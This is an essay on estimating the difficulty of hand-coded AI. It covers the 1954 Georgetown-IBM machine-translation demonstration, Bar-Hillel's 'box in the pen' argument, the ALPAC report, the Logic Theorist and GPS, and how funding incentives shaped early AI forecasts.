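# Estimating the difficulty of hand-coded AI, and how funding affects expert claims that AI is near

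## What hand-coded AI is and why its difficulty is in question

Hand-coded AI, also called symbolic AI, is artificial intelligence whose knowledge and reasoning steps people write out as explicit rules, facts and procedures. It was the main approach to AI from the 1950s into the 1980s, and many researchers expected it to lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. It has not done so, and it is unclear whether anyone could have judged beforehand how much work that would take. The question is harder to answer because the people best placed to make the estimate often depended on funders who wanted to hear that success was near.

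### Three routes to AI

A very small hand-coded program might hold three facts:

- Maria is in the kitchen.
- The kitchen is in the house.
- The house is in Lisbon.

It might also hold two rules:

- If X is in Y, and Y is in Z, then X is in Z.
- If X is in Lisbon, then X is in Portugal.

The program finds facts that match the "if" part of a rule, adds the "then" part to its store, and repeats until it can add nothing new. The first rule and the first two facts show that Maria is in the house. Applied again with the third fact, the same rule shows that she is in Lisbon, and the second rule then shows that she is in Portugal. The program derived this conclusion itself, through steps that anyone can inspect.

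If someone adds that Maria is in a photograph and that the photograph is in a drawer, the program wrongly concludes that Maria is in the drawer. A programmer can fix this by distinguishing being in a picture from being in a room, but "in a film", "in a dream" and "in a bad mood" will need other fixes, and nobody knows how many everyday life requires. Researchers call a store of this kind a knowledge base. Cyc, the best-known attempt to write one for common sense, went on for about forty years.

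Learned AI gets its behaviour from data. A language model starts as a very large set of numerical parameters with arbitrary values. A training program feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can usually handle Maria and her photograph, although no one wrote a rule for either.

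Brain emulation would copy a design that already works. Researchers would scan a particular brain and simulate it on a computer in enough detail that the simulation behaves like the original. No one has done this with a human brain.

The strongest AI systems as of December 2026 are all learned rather than hand-coded. Their success shows that machines can do a great deal of mental work, which the pioneers of hand-coded AI had to assume. It does not show how hard it is to hand-code AI, because the companies that trained these systems never had to write the knowledge out, and there is no way to convert a training budget into a number of rules. Nor does the greater progress of learned systems show that hand-coded AI is impossible.

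### Routine effort and insight

The difficulty of a problem here means the total person-years, money or calendar time needed to solve it. For hand-coded AI, this covers two separate questions: how much work a specified job takes, and whether finishing it would produce intelligence.

Suppose a team sets out to write a million common-sense rules at ten minutes each. That would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly ninety person-years. If ten minutes is the wrong figure, the team will find out in the first month and can correct the total. But the time it takes to write the rules doesn't show whether a program with a million of them could follow a newspaper story. The team could therefore estimate the rule-writing time accurately and still be badly wrong in forecasting human-level AI.

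In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew a closely related distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is routine work whose steps people already know and can estimate, while insight means new ideas, whose arrival nobody can schedule. They argued that people forecast grind fairly well, even when the work is partly creative. Video game publishers, for example, often announce release dates that are too early, but seldom absurdly so. Their extreme case was Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the work of many engineers averages out into a predictable curve.

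Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on routine effort only if the forecaster first makes a good case that AI requires nothing more. They found that many predictions don't make this case, especially those that expect AI as soon as computers match some measure of the brain, such as its operations per second. They thought brain emulation was one of the few proposals that did, since its plan consists largely of better scanning and more computing. Hand-coded AI is harder to classify, because writing more rules is routine, but finding a form of rule that can handle photographs, dreams and moods may not be.

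### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Those points govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Armstrong and Sotala asked how one would estimate the time to a proof, and suggested only that the problem's age was a hint that a solution was not close.

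On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Such checkers apply explicit rules to explicit statements, much as the program about Maria does, but finding the proof required a learned system.

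Forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much later than 2026, when one was announced. In July 2025, the median forecast from 65 users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was April 2044, as shown beside the related question by casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate was still 2035 only days before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

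A specialist's judgement from about three months before the proof suggests why. In August 2026 Anthropic published a partial result on the hypothesis, which Claude had produced after being asked to attack the full problem. Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed and had handed the vetting to 60 subordinate copies of itself. The magazine asked the number theorist James Maynard about the prospects, and he saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right. Mowshowitz's timeline for the successful argument starts on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI announced that day, and ends on 16 November. An expert could therefore have judged every known approach correctly in August and still been unable to predict when the proof would come, because it grew out of an idea from October.

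The episode therefore supports the claim that the timing of insights is hard to predict, but it is one case, and the forecasts were less confident than their medians suggest. Metaculus shows the middle half of the probability distribution next to the median, and in July 2025 that range ran from June 2030 to February 2075. The forecasters as a group thus gave a proof about a one in four chance of arriving before June 2030, so an early proof should not be very surprising. It also does not show that insights generally arrive early, since other problems may stay open long after their median dates.

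It is also an easier case than human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala had pointed out that everyone knew what was missing for the Riemann hypothesis, a proof of a clearly stated claim, whereas nobody can list the ideas missing for AI. They allowed that any one of several different insights might be enough, which would make success more likely, but they wanted good reasons for assuming this.

Some people respond to the surprise by saying that a problem solved sooner than expected must have been easier than expected. Häggström regards this as an evasion and cites AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, who answered that if this was true of the Riemann hypothesis, then finding far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than expected. Both remarks treat difficulty as a fixed property of the problem that the solution reveals. If difficulty means resources spent, it also depends on who is working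 and with what tools. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for well over a century, and the last stretch took one of them about six weeks with Claude. A forecast based on the pace of unaided mathematicians left out the progress of AI, which mattered most.

The length of the finished proof was also a poor guide to its difficulty. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the shorter proof passed every check. An estimate of difficulty based on length would therefore have changed greatly within a week. Estimating the difficulty of hand-coded AI by counting the rules it would need may have the same weakness.

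Armstrong and Sotala's other example was P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes a report that bettors raised the chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof, and calls the jump an overreaction. The bettors had mainly learned something about AI, so such a large change shows that their odds never measured how hard P versus NP is.

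### How forecasts go wrong

Even where the work is mostly routine, a forecast can fail for several reasons:

- Ignorance: the forecaster lacks the information that a good estimate needs. Errors from this source alone should fall on both sides of the truth.
- The planning fallacy: people underestimate the time and money that their own project will take, even when they know that similar projects overran. These errors lean one way, and they are sincere.
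- Incentive bias: the speaker gains money, status or influence if others believe the claim, and the claim bends accordingly. The speaker may be lying, or may simply not look hard at a convenient belief.
- Selection bias: people who already hold a view are likelier to enter the group that is asked. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on it.
- Publication bias: some predictions are likelier than others to reach print or to stay in memory. A newspaper has more use for "ten years" than for "I have no idea".

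Selection and publication bias can distort a collection of forecasts even if every forecaster is honest and careful, and researchers have tried to measure how much they distort predictions about AI. The planning fallacy affects people who forecast their own projects. Armstrong and Sotala cite 1994 experiments by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross for the finding that managers estimate a project's length well as long as they are not directly involved in it. This is a problem for AI forecasts because the people who know most about an AI project are usually the ones running it.

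### Cost estimates for public works

The planning fallacy and incentive bias are hard for an outsider to tell apart, because both make a project look cheaper and quicker than it is. The best measurements of these underestimates come from transport. The promoter of a railway or bridge has to state a cost before the authorities decide whether to build it, and the accounts later show the actual cost.

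In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They describe the study as the first statistically significant one on the subject. They found "with overwhelming statistical significance" that the estimates used to decide whether to build were systematically too low, and that the overruns came to billions of dollars. They concluded that error could not explain the pattern and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". They advised legislators, investors and the public not to trust figures from promoters and their analysts.

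They argue that if the estimates were wrong for technical reasons, such as poor data or immature methods, overestimates should be as frequent and as large as underestimates. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) repeats this argument and also reports that passenger numbers on urban railways systematically fell short of forecasts. Cost estimates were too low and benefit estimates too high, so both errors helped projects win approval. It is difficult to see why honest technical mistakes would consistently favor approval.

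Honest optimism, however, could produce the same pattern. The symmetry argument rules out random error, but the planning fallacy is systematic, and an engineer who is enthusiastic about a tramline may sincerely expect low costs and high ridership. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg himself identifies both optimism bias, which is psychological, and strategic misrepresentation, which is political, as problems with conventional forecasting. A record skewed toward overruns does not by itself show how much each contributed.

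Selection could add to the effect even if no single estimate were biased. Suppose ten projects will each cost 100 million, and honest, unbiased estimates of their costs are spread evenly between 80 and 120 million. If a ministry funds only the projects with estimates below 95 million, every project it funds will overrun. A study of completed projects includes only those that somebody chose to fund. Promoters may still have lied, and the sums at stake give them a clear motive, but the 2002 study is much stronger evidence that estimates are distorted than that anyone distorted them on purpose. The distortion is what matters to someone deciding whether to believe an estimate.

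Funders of AI face the same three possibilities with less evidence. Building a railway takes mostly routine effort, and its true cost becomes known within years. A forecast of human-level AI also has to account for missing insights, and it can go unchecked for a whole career. Flyvbjerg recommends correcting for both optimism and misrepresentation by taking the outside view, in which the planner sets aside the details of the project and compares the new estimate with the actual results of similar past projects. An early application, to a planned tramline in Edinburgh, could draw on decades of transport records. Nobody has completed a human-level AI from hand-written rules, so the closest available record is the history of projects that attempted part of the job, starting with machine translation in 1954.

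## Machine translation by hand-written rules, 1954–1966

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer printed English translations of Russian sentences in the first public demonstration of machine translation. Léon Dostert, director of Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics, and Cuthbert Hurd of IBM led the joint project. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, wrote the translation rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

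### Six rules and 250 dictionary entries

The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, which were whole words, stems or endings. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins reconstructs a list of just over sixty sentences and notes that the dictionary held only the vocabulary they required. Most of the sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes". The rest touched on law, politics and military affairs, and journalists mostly quoted those.

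One newspaper favorite was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." In the project's spelling the Russian begins *vyelyichyina ugla*. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, gives the codes that Garvin attached to each entry, and the program used them as follows:

1. *Vyelyichyina* has one English equivalent and no code that calls for a decision, so the program copies out "magnitude".
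2. The dictionary splits *ugla* into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The stem has two equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and carries the code 121. This tells the program to check the next entry and take the first equivalent if it finds 221 there, or the second if it finds 222. The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program chooses "angle".
3. The ending has the equivalent "of" and the code 131, which tells the program to look for a 23 on the entry before. There is none, so it puts "of" in front of the noun and gets "of angle".

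The program translates the rest of the sentence the same way. It would normally translate the last ending as "to", but it finds a 23 on the preposition before it, which it has already translated as "to", so it leaves the ending blank.

The program's choice between "coal" and "angle" impressed reporters, but it was easier than it looked because the two Russian words have different endings. Other choices worked only for the sentences on the list. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code attached to the word before it. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears" and "law" the code for "constitutes", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation." Russian can use the same verb to say that Vladimir is the director, but the program would still have translated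 it as "appears".

The list also had no questions, negatives or compound sentences. Hutchins does not regard the demonstration as a fake, because the program really ran and, with a bigger dictionary, could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But he concludes that Garvin had tailored the dictionary entries for the general sentences specifically for the demonstration, and that nobody could have extended the program to ordinary text by the same method.

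### Dostert's forecast and the money

Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" (between 1957 and 1959) the electronic conversion of meaning in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". Hurd expected IBM to have a special translating computer ready on the same schedule. Dostert qualified his forecast by calling the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and saying that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

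Newspapers mostly repeated the optimism, often word for word from IBM's press release. The New York Times reported on its front page that the scholars involved expected translation to become "quick, accurate and easy" within a few years (reprinted in Hutchins 1994, *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*). Some coverage was more skeptical. An editorial in the Christian Science Monitor pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words, and Time's *Translation Trouble* called the only language translated so far "a few words of artificial baby talk".

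Dostert said that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The dictionary would grow eightyfold but the number of rules only about seventeenfold, so a typical rule would have to cover far more words than in the demonstration. An experiment with 250 entries could not test that assumption. Hutchins notes that the 100-rule figure was not in the press release, so Dostert presumably gave it in answer to a journalist, and nobody knows how confident he was in it.

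Both partners stood to gain from the publicity. IBM had put the computer, its model 701, on the market the previous April, and Dostert wanted money for research. Hutchins thinks the money was probably Dostert's more important aim. But Dostert may also have believed what he said. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and returned an enthusiast. A year after the demonstration, in a book for specialists, he still made large claims for it, including that it had shown no need for human editing.

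Georgetown did not get its first government grant until June 1956. The grant officially came from the National Science Foundation, but the money came from the CIA, whose director was a friend of Dostert's. The new team of more than twenty researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned them. By January 1957, the earlier of Dostert's two forecast dates, four groups at Georgetown were each trying a different method. The funding delay partly excuses the missed date, but by then the program behind the forecast had turned out to be a dead end.

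Elsewhere the field grew quickly. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that in 1952 there was the equivalent of about three full-time researchers worldwide, with some $10,000 a year between them. By 1958 there were 200 to 250, with about $3 million, half of it spent in the United States. The American funders were the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. Their total spending over about ten years is usually given as $20 million, but Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, went through the accounts and thinks American research on translation received closer to $12–13 million. The $20 million figure includes foreign research, loosely related linguistics and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

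### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, began working on machine translation at MIT in 1951, when almost nobody else was doing it. In late 1958 he visited nearly all the major American groups for a survey sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research. Some researchers told him that fully automatic, high-quality translation was close. He thought it was unattainable and gave his reasons in an appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960), *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

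His example is a short story about a boy, Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Assuming "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play, anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without thinking. Grammar does not help, since both meanings are nouns. Readers can choose because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and no translation program had that information.

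Many researchers thought that a program could settle such cases by examining enough of the surrounding words. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested this in a 1949 memorandum that helped start the field. Bar-Hillel replied that the surrounding words are enough only for a reader who knows about the world. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, but "pen" has a different meaning in each, so a program that chose meanings by which words occur together would get one of the sentences wrong.

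Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that the machine could be given the missing knowledge. He replied that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know too many facts to list. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. A program can derive such facts from one stored number and a few rules of arithmetic, which weakens this part of his argument. Bar-Hillel admitted that a machine might draw the same inferences as a person. His better point was that nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw them when a person would. The Cyc project later tried to write down knowledge of this kind by hand.

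The conclusion was also narrower than the title suggests. Bar-Hillel allowed that a scientific article might contain no sentence like the one about the pen. He claimed only that such sentences sometimes occur, so any system meant to match a qualified human translator would need a human editor. Masterman (1959), who led a research group in Cambridge, answered an early version of the argument by defending a lower target, fully automatic translation that was "reasonably idiomatic", which Bar-Hillel's argument did not rule out.

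Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept thinking they were nearly finished. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, counting only the choice of words. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 versions remain. The four remaining words are the hard ones, even though the program seems to have done nearly all of the work. He called this mistake the "80% fallacy" because the last fifth of a job can take many times the effort of the first four-fifths, and he thought a few percent could never be done, whatever the effort.

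The Georgetown demonstration left out the hard words. Its dictionary gave each entry at most two English equivalents, chosen to suit the sentences on the list, and a code on a neighboring entry could always decide between them. If "pen" only ever means a playpen in the sentences to be translated, a program needs just one meaning for it and will always be right. A larger dictionary has to include the other meanings of "pen" and of the words around it. The difficulty of translating ordinary text therefore could not be estimated from the demonstration. It was good evidence that a computer could carry out translation rules, but hardly any evidence of how many rules ordinary text would need.

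### The ALPAC review

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for all three funding agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an expert committee. In April 1964 the Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. One of them, Anthony Oettinger, had already blamed the belief in fully automatic translation on "propagandists" and the "wishful thinking" of potential users (Oettinger 1963).

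*Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the ALPAC committee, includes a test of how well readers understood Russian papers in different translations, and figures from the US Air Force, which ran a machine translation service with human editors.

| | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' comprehension, physics | 29% lower without editing, 13% lower with it | the standard for comparison |
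| Delivery time | 109 days on average | Air Force contractors: usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words; Joint Publications Research Service: 50 pages in 15 days |
| Cost per 1,000 words | $36, with editing | in-house $40; contractors $33; Joint Publications Research Service $16 |

The last price is per 1,000 English words and the others are per 1,000 Russian words, so they are not exactly comparable. Most of the machine service's delay came from editing, production and queues between stages. But the editing was necessary. In samples from a Russian article on space biology, the Air Force system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", and a descendant of the Georgetown system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets".

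ALPAC found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that none was "in immediate prospect". It also found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation agency, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee advised the government to support practical aids for human translators, and Pierce separately proposed $2.5–3 million a year for basic research on language with computers. He wanted much of this work done on a large scale, because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

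The committee did not say when good machine translation would arrive. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Although he had much to gain from giving a confident date, Yngve said that this required basic knowledge nobody yet had, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would get it.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. The Lighthill report later had roughly the same effect on British AI research. But American work on machine translation had already begun to decline. Georgetown's funding stopped in 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. A few groups carried on, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975.

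### Was ALPAC short-sighted?

Critics objected at once. Titus (1967) complained that bad publicity from the report had put the technology's future in doubt when it was "a scant twelve years old". Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and had not justified their cost, but he makes several criticisms of the report. The committee printed the Georgetown sentences of 1954 beside output from the 1960s and remarked that the older ones were more readable. But the Georgetown system was a showpiece built for those sentences, while the later systems worked on unprepared text and two of them were still experimental. In a small trial, eight translators found editing machine output harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main report quoted an unhappy editor at length. The committee also considered only the American government's need to read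 Russian, and overlooked businesses and other countries that had to work in several languages. Research continued in Europe and Japan.

The agencies had asked whether the current work would soon save them money. ALPAC had good evidence on that question and was mostly right. Its figures could not show how far machine translation might improve with another twenty years of work, but many people took the report as proof that it was hopeless.

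### How usable translation arrived

Rule-based translation eventually became useful, though at a lower standard than Dostert had promised. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and developed a system that led to Systran. The US Air Force began using Systran in 1970 to read Russian technical documents, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976. Its developers spent decades adding dictionary entries and rules, and many people used its rough translations to get the gist of a text or edited them into finished ones. In Canada, another rule-based system, Météo, translated public weather forecasts from English into French from the late 1970s. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns, so the 1954 approach suited them well.

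Better translation of general text came from programs that learned from data. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM took the Canadian parliament's proceedings in English and French and had a program estimate from millions of sentences how likely each word was to translate another, without linguists writing translation rules. Google launched a service based on similar statistical methods in 2006, and in 2016 began replacing it with neural networks, which train on pairs of translated sentences and take the whole sentence into account. Today's language models learn from far more text, most of it not translations, and usually interpret "pen" correctly as an enclosure in "The box was in the pen."

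Fluent translation of general text arrived roughly half a century later than Dostert predicted, by a method he had not proposed. Bar-Hillel was wrong that no "imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen", but in the same survey he wrote that he did not believe machines unable to learn would ever consistently produce high-quality translations. He did not guess when machines would be able to learn.

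## General problem-solving programs and the founders' predictions, 1955–1973

In August 1955, about twenty months after the Georgetown demonstration, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on machine intelligence. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester managed research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had founded information theory. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence".

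### A summer's work for $13,500

The four conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They thought ten well-chosen people could make "a significant advance" toward at least one of these goals in two months. They believed the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than a lack of computer capacity.

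Rochester was more cautious in his own part of the proposal. He thought a machine could be made to show originality either by copying the brain or by writing programs for particular problems that need originality. He expected either approach to succeed eventually, but was unsure "how many years or generations it would take".

The application asked for $13,500, more than half of it for six salaries of $1,200. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. He told McCarthy that the foundation was willing to make "a modest gamble" but hesitated to risk a substantial amount on a field that was still hard to grasp.

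In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff reconstructs the summer from participants' notes. The meetings ran for about eight weeks, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, and a typical session had between three and eight people. Most participants worked on their own ideas. McCarthy had hoped the group would produce a specific result, but it did not.

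### The Logic Theorist

Two of the short-term visitors, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had nearly finished a program that could find proofs in elementary logic. Simon was a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Newell and their programmer, Cliff Shaw, worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose main client was the US Air Force.

Their program, the Logic Theorist, began with a list of axioms and a statement to prove. It worked backward from the statement, using four methods:

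- Substitution: find a known theorem that turns into the statement when other expressions replace its letters.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
- Forward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "a implies b", then try to prove "b implies c".
- Backward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "b implies c", then try to prove "a implies b".

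Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe how the program proved "p implies p". It first tries substitution but finds no suitable theorem. It then tries detachment, which would require proving "p", a hopeless task because p could stand for any statement, true or false. Finally, it uses forward chaining and finds the known theorem "p implies (p or p)", which completes the proof because the remaining step, "(p or p) implies p", is an axiom.

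The researchers gave the program the first 52 theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic of logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it found a new and better proof than the book's for one theorem. Newell and colleagues estimated that their best method of exhaustive search would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

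Nobody had tailored these theorems to the program, which makes this a much fairer test than the Georgetown demonstration. But Whitehead and Russell had arranged them so that each followed fairly easily from earlier ones, and the program could use every theorem it had already proved. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed without them. When the researchers restored one helpful theorem, it needed three steps and fifteen minutes.

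Extra knowledge could also slow the program down. It took 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, but only 15 minutes with the axioms and one well-chosen theorem, because the longer list led it to try more approaches that failed. The time also rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step in a proof. These results, published by 1958, suggested that the method would have trouble with long proofs and large stores of knowledge.

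### The General Problem Solver

The three researchers next tried to separate the problem-solving method from the subject of the problem. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented the result, the General Problem Solver (GPS). According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a user describes the starting state, the goal and the permitted operations, and supplies a table showing which operations reduce which kinds of difference. GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, looks up an operation that reduces it, applies the operation and compares again. If it cannot apply the operation yet, it first tries to reach a state in which it can.

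Suppose GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

1. R is on the left and should be on the right. The table lists an operation that swaps the two sides of an "and", which gives "(not-P implies Q) and R".
2. The bracket contains "implies" where the goal has "or". Another operation rewrites "A implies B" as "not-A or B". Since not-not-P is just P, this gives "(P or Q) and R".
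3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives "(Q or P) and R", which is the goal.

GPS was general in the sense that it used the same search procedure for many puzzles, but a person still had to hand-code the states, operations and table for each one, which was a large part of the work. Logic has a short list of permitted operations, and anyone can see when two formulas differ, but nobody knew what the table should contain for office politics or a conversation about a lost toy.

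### Combinatorial explosion

GPS and the Logic Theorist had to search among possibilities whose number grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Chess illustrates this combinatorial explosion. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so after one move by each side there are about 35 × 35, or 1,225, possible lines of play. After five moves by each side, ten in all, there are about 35 to the tenth power, or roughly 2.8 million billion.

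The computer that ran the Logic Theorist performed about 15,000 operations a second. Even if it could have examined a line of play in a single operation, it would have needed more than 5,000 years to search those ten moves. A machine a thousand times faster could look fewer than two moves further ahead in the same time.

Programs can skip many of these lines. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it always examines the best moves first, the ten-move search shrinks to about 105 million final positions. The growth is still exponential, but the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. AI researchers used the word "heuristic" for rules of thumb that guide or shorten a search.

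The founders knew that search was a problem. The Dartmouth proposal called trying every possible answer inefficient, and Ray Solomonoff's notes from the summer record McCarthy's view that speeding up search was the only real problem. But they could not tell how much general rules of thumb would limit the growth in search on harder problems.

### The ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them with much of the argument.

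| Prediction for 1967 | What happened by December 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match | Mostly hand-coded, with very fast search on special chips |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably in 1996, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s; more clearly in November 2026, with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude | Hand-coded in 1996, learned in 2026 |
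| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; David Cope's imitations of classical composers impressed some listeners in the 1990s | Hand-written rules that recombined existing music; newer systems are learned |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | Not fulfilled, though computer models became common in psychology | None |

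People had posed both of the mathematical problems in the table, so they might still not count under a strict reading of "discover". The chess prediction came true thirty years late, with Deep Blue. Deep Blue was hand-coded, but it examined some 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer of 1967 could have. Better hardware, largely the result of routine engineering, supplied much of what Simon and Newell had hoped to get from clever heuristics.

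Simon based the predictions on existing programs and the speed of research. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", and the chess programs he could cite covered only the rudiments of the game. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who also worked at RAND, was not impressed. In a *Letter to the Editor* (Bellman 1958), he offered "Never make negative predictions" as a "Principle of Optimism" for anyone who wanted to be honored as a prophet in his own time.

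Simon never took the predictions back. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for the reference, Simon replied that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). By then the chess prediction had come true and the theorem prediction arguably had, but all four deadlines had passed three decades earlier, so his claim of success is defensible only if the dates do not matter.

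### Which famous quotations hold up

Muehlhauser (2016), who was studying AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI was highest from 1956 to 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme it was.

In the best-known prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this refers to human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative costs. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still do better to leave the typing to him. People could likewise keep those jobs even if machines were capable of doing them,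 so Simon may have meant his prediction literally. On either reading, machines were still far from fulfilling it by 1980.

Minsky's 1967 forecast that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" is also unqualified in its original context. In 1961 he had said more cautiously that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime.

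The most extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Minsky had told him to expect a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach at Stanford, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

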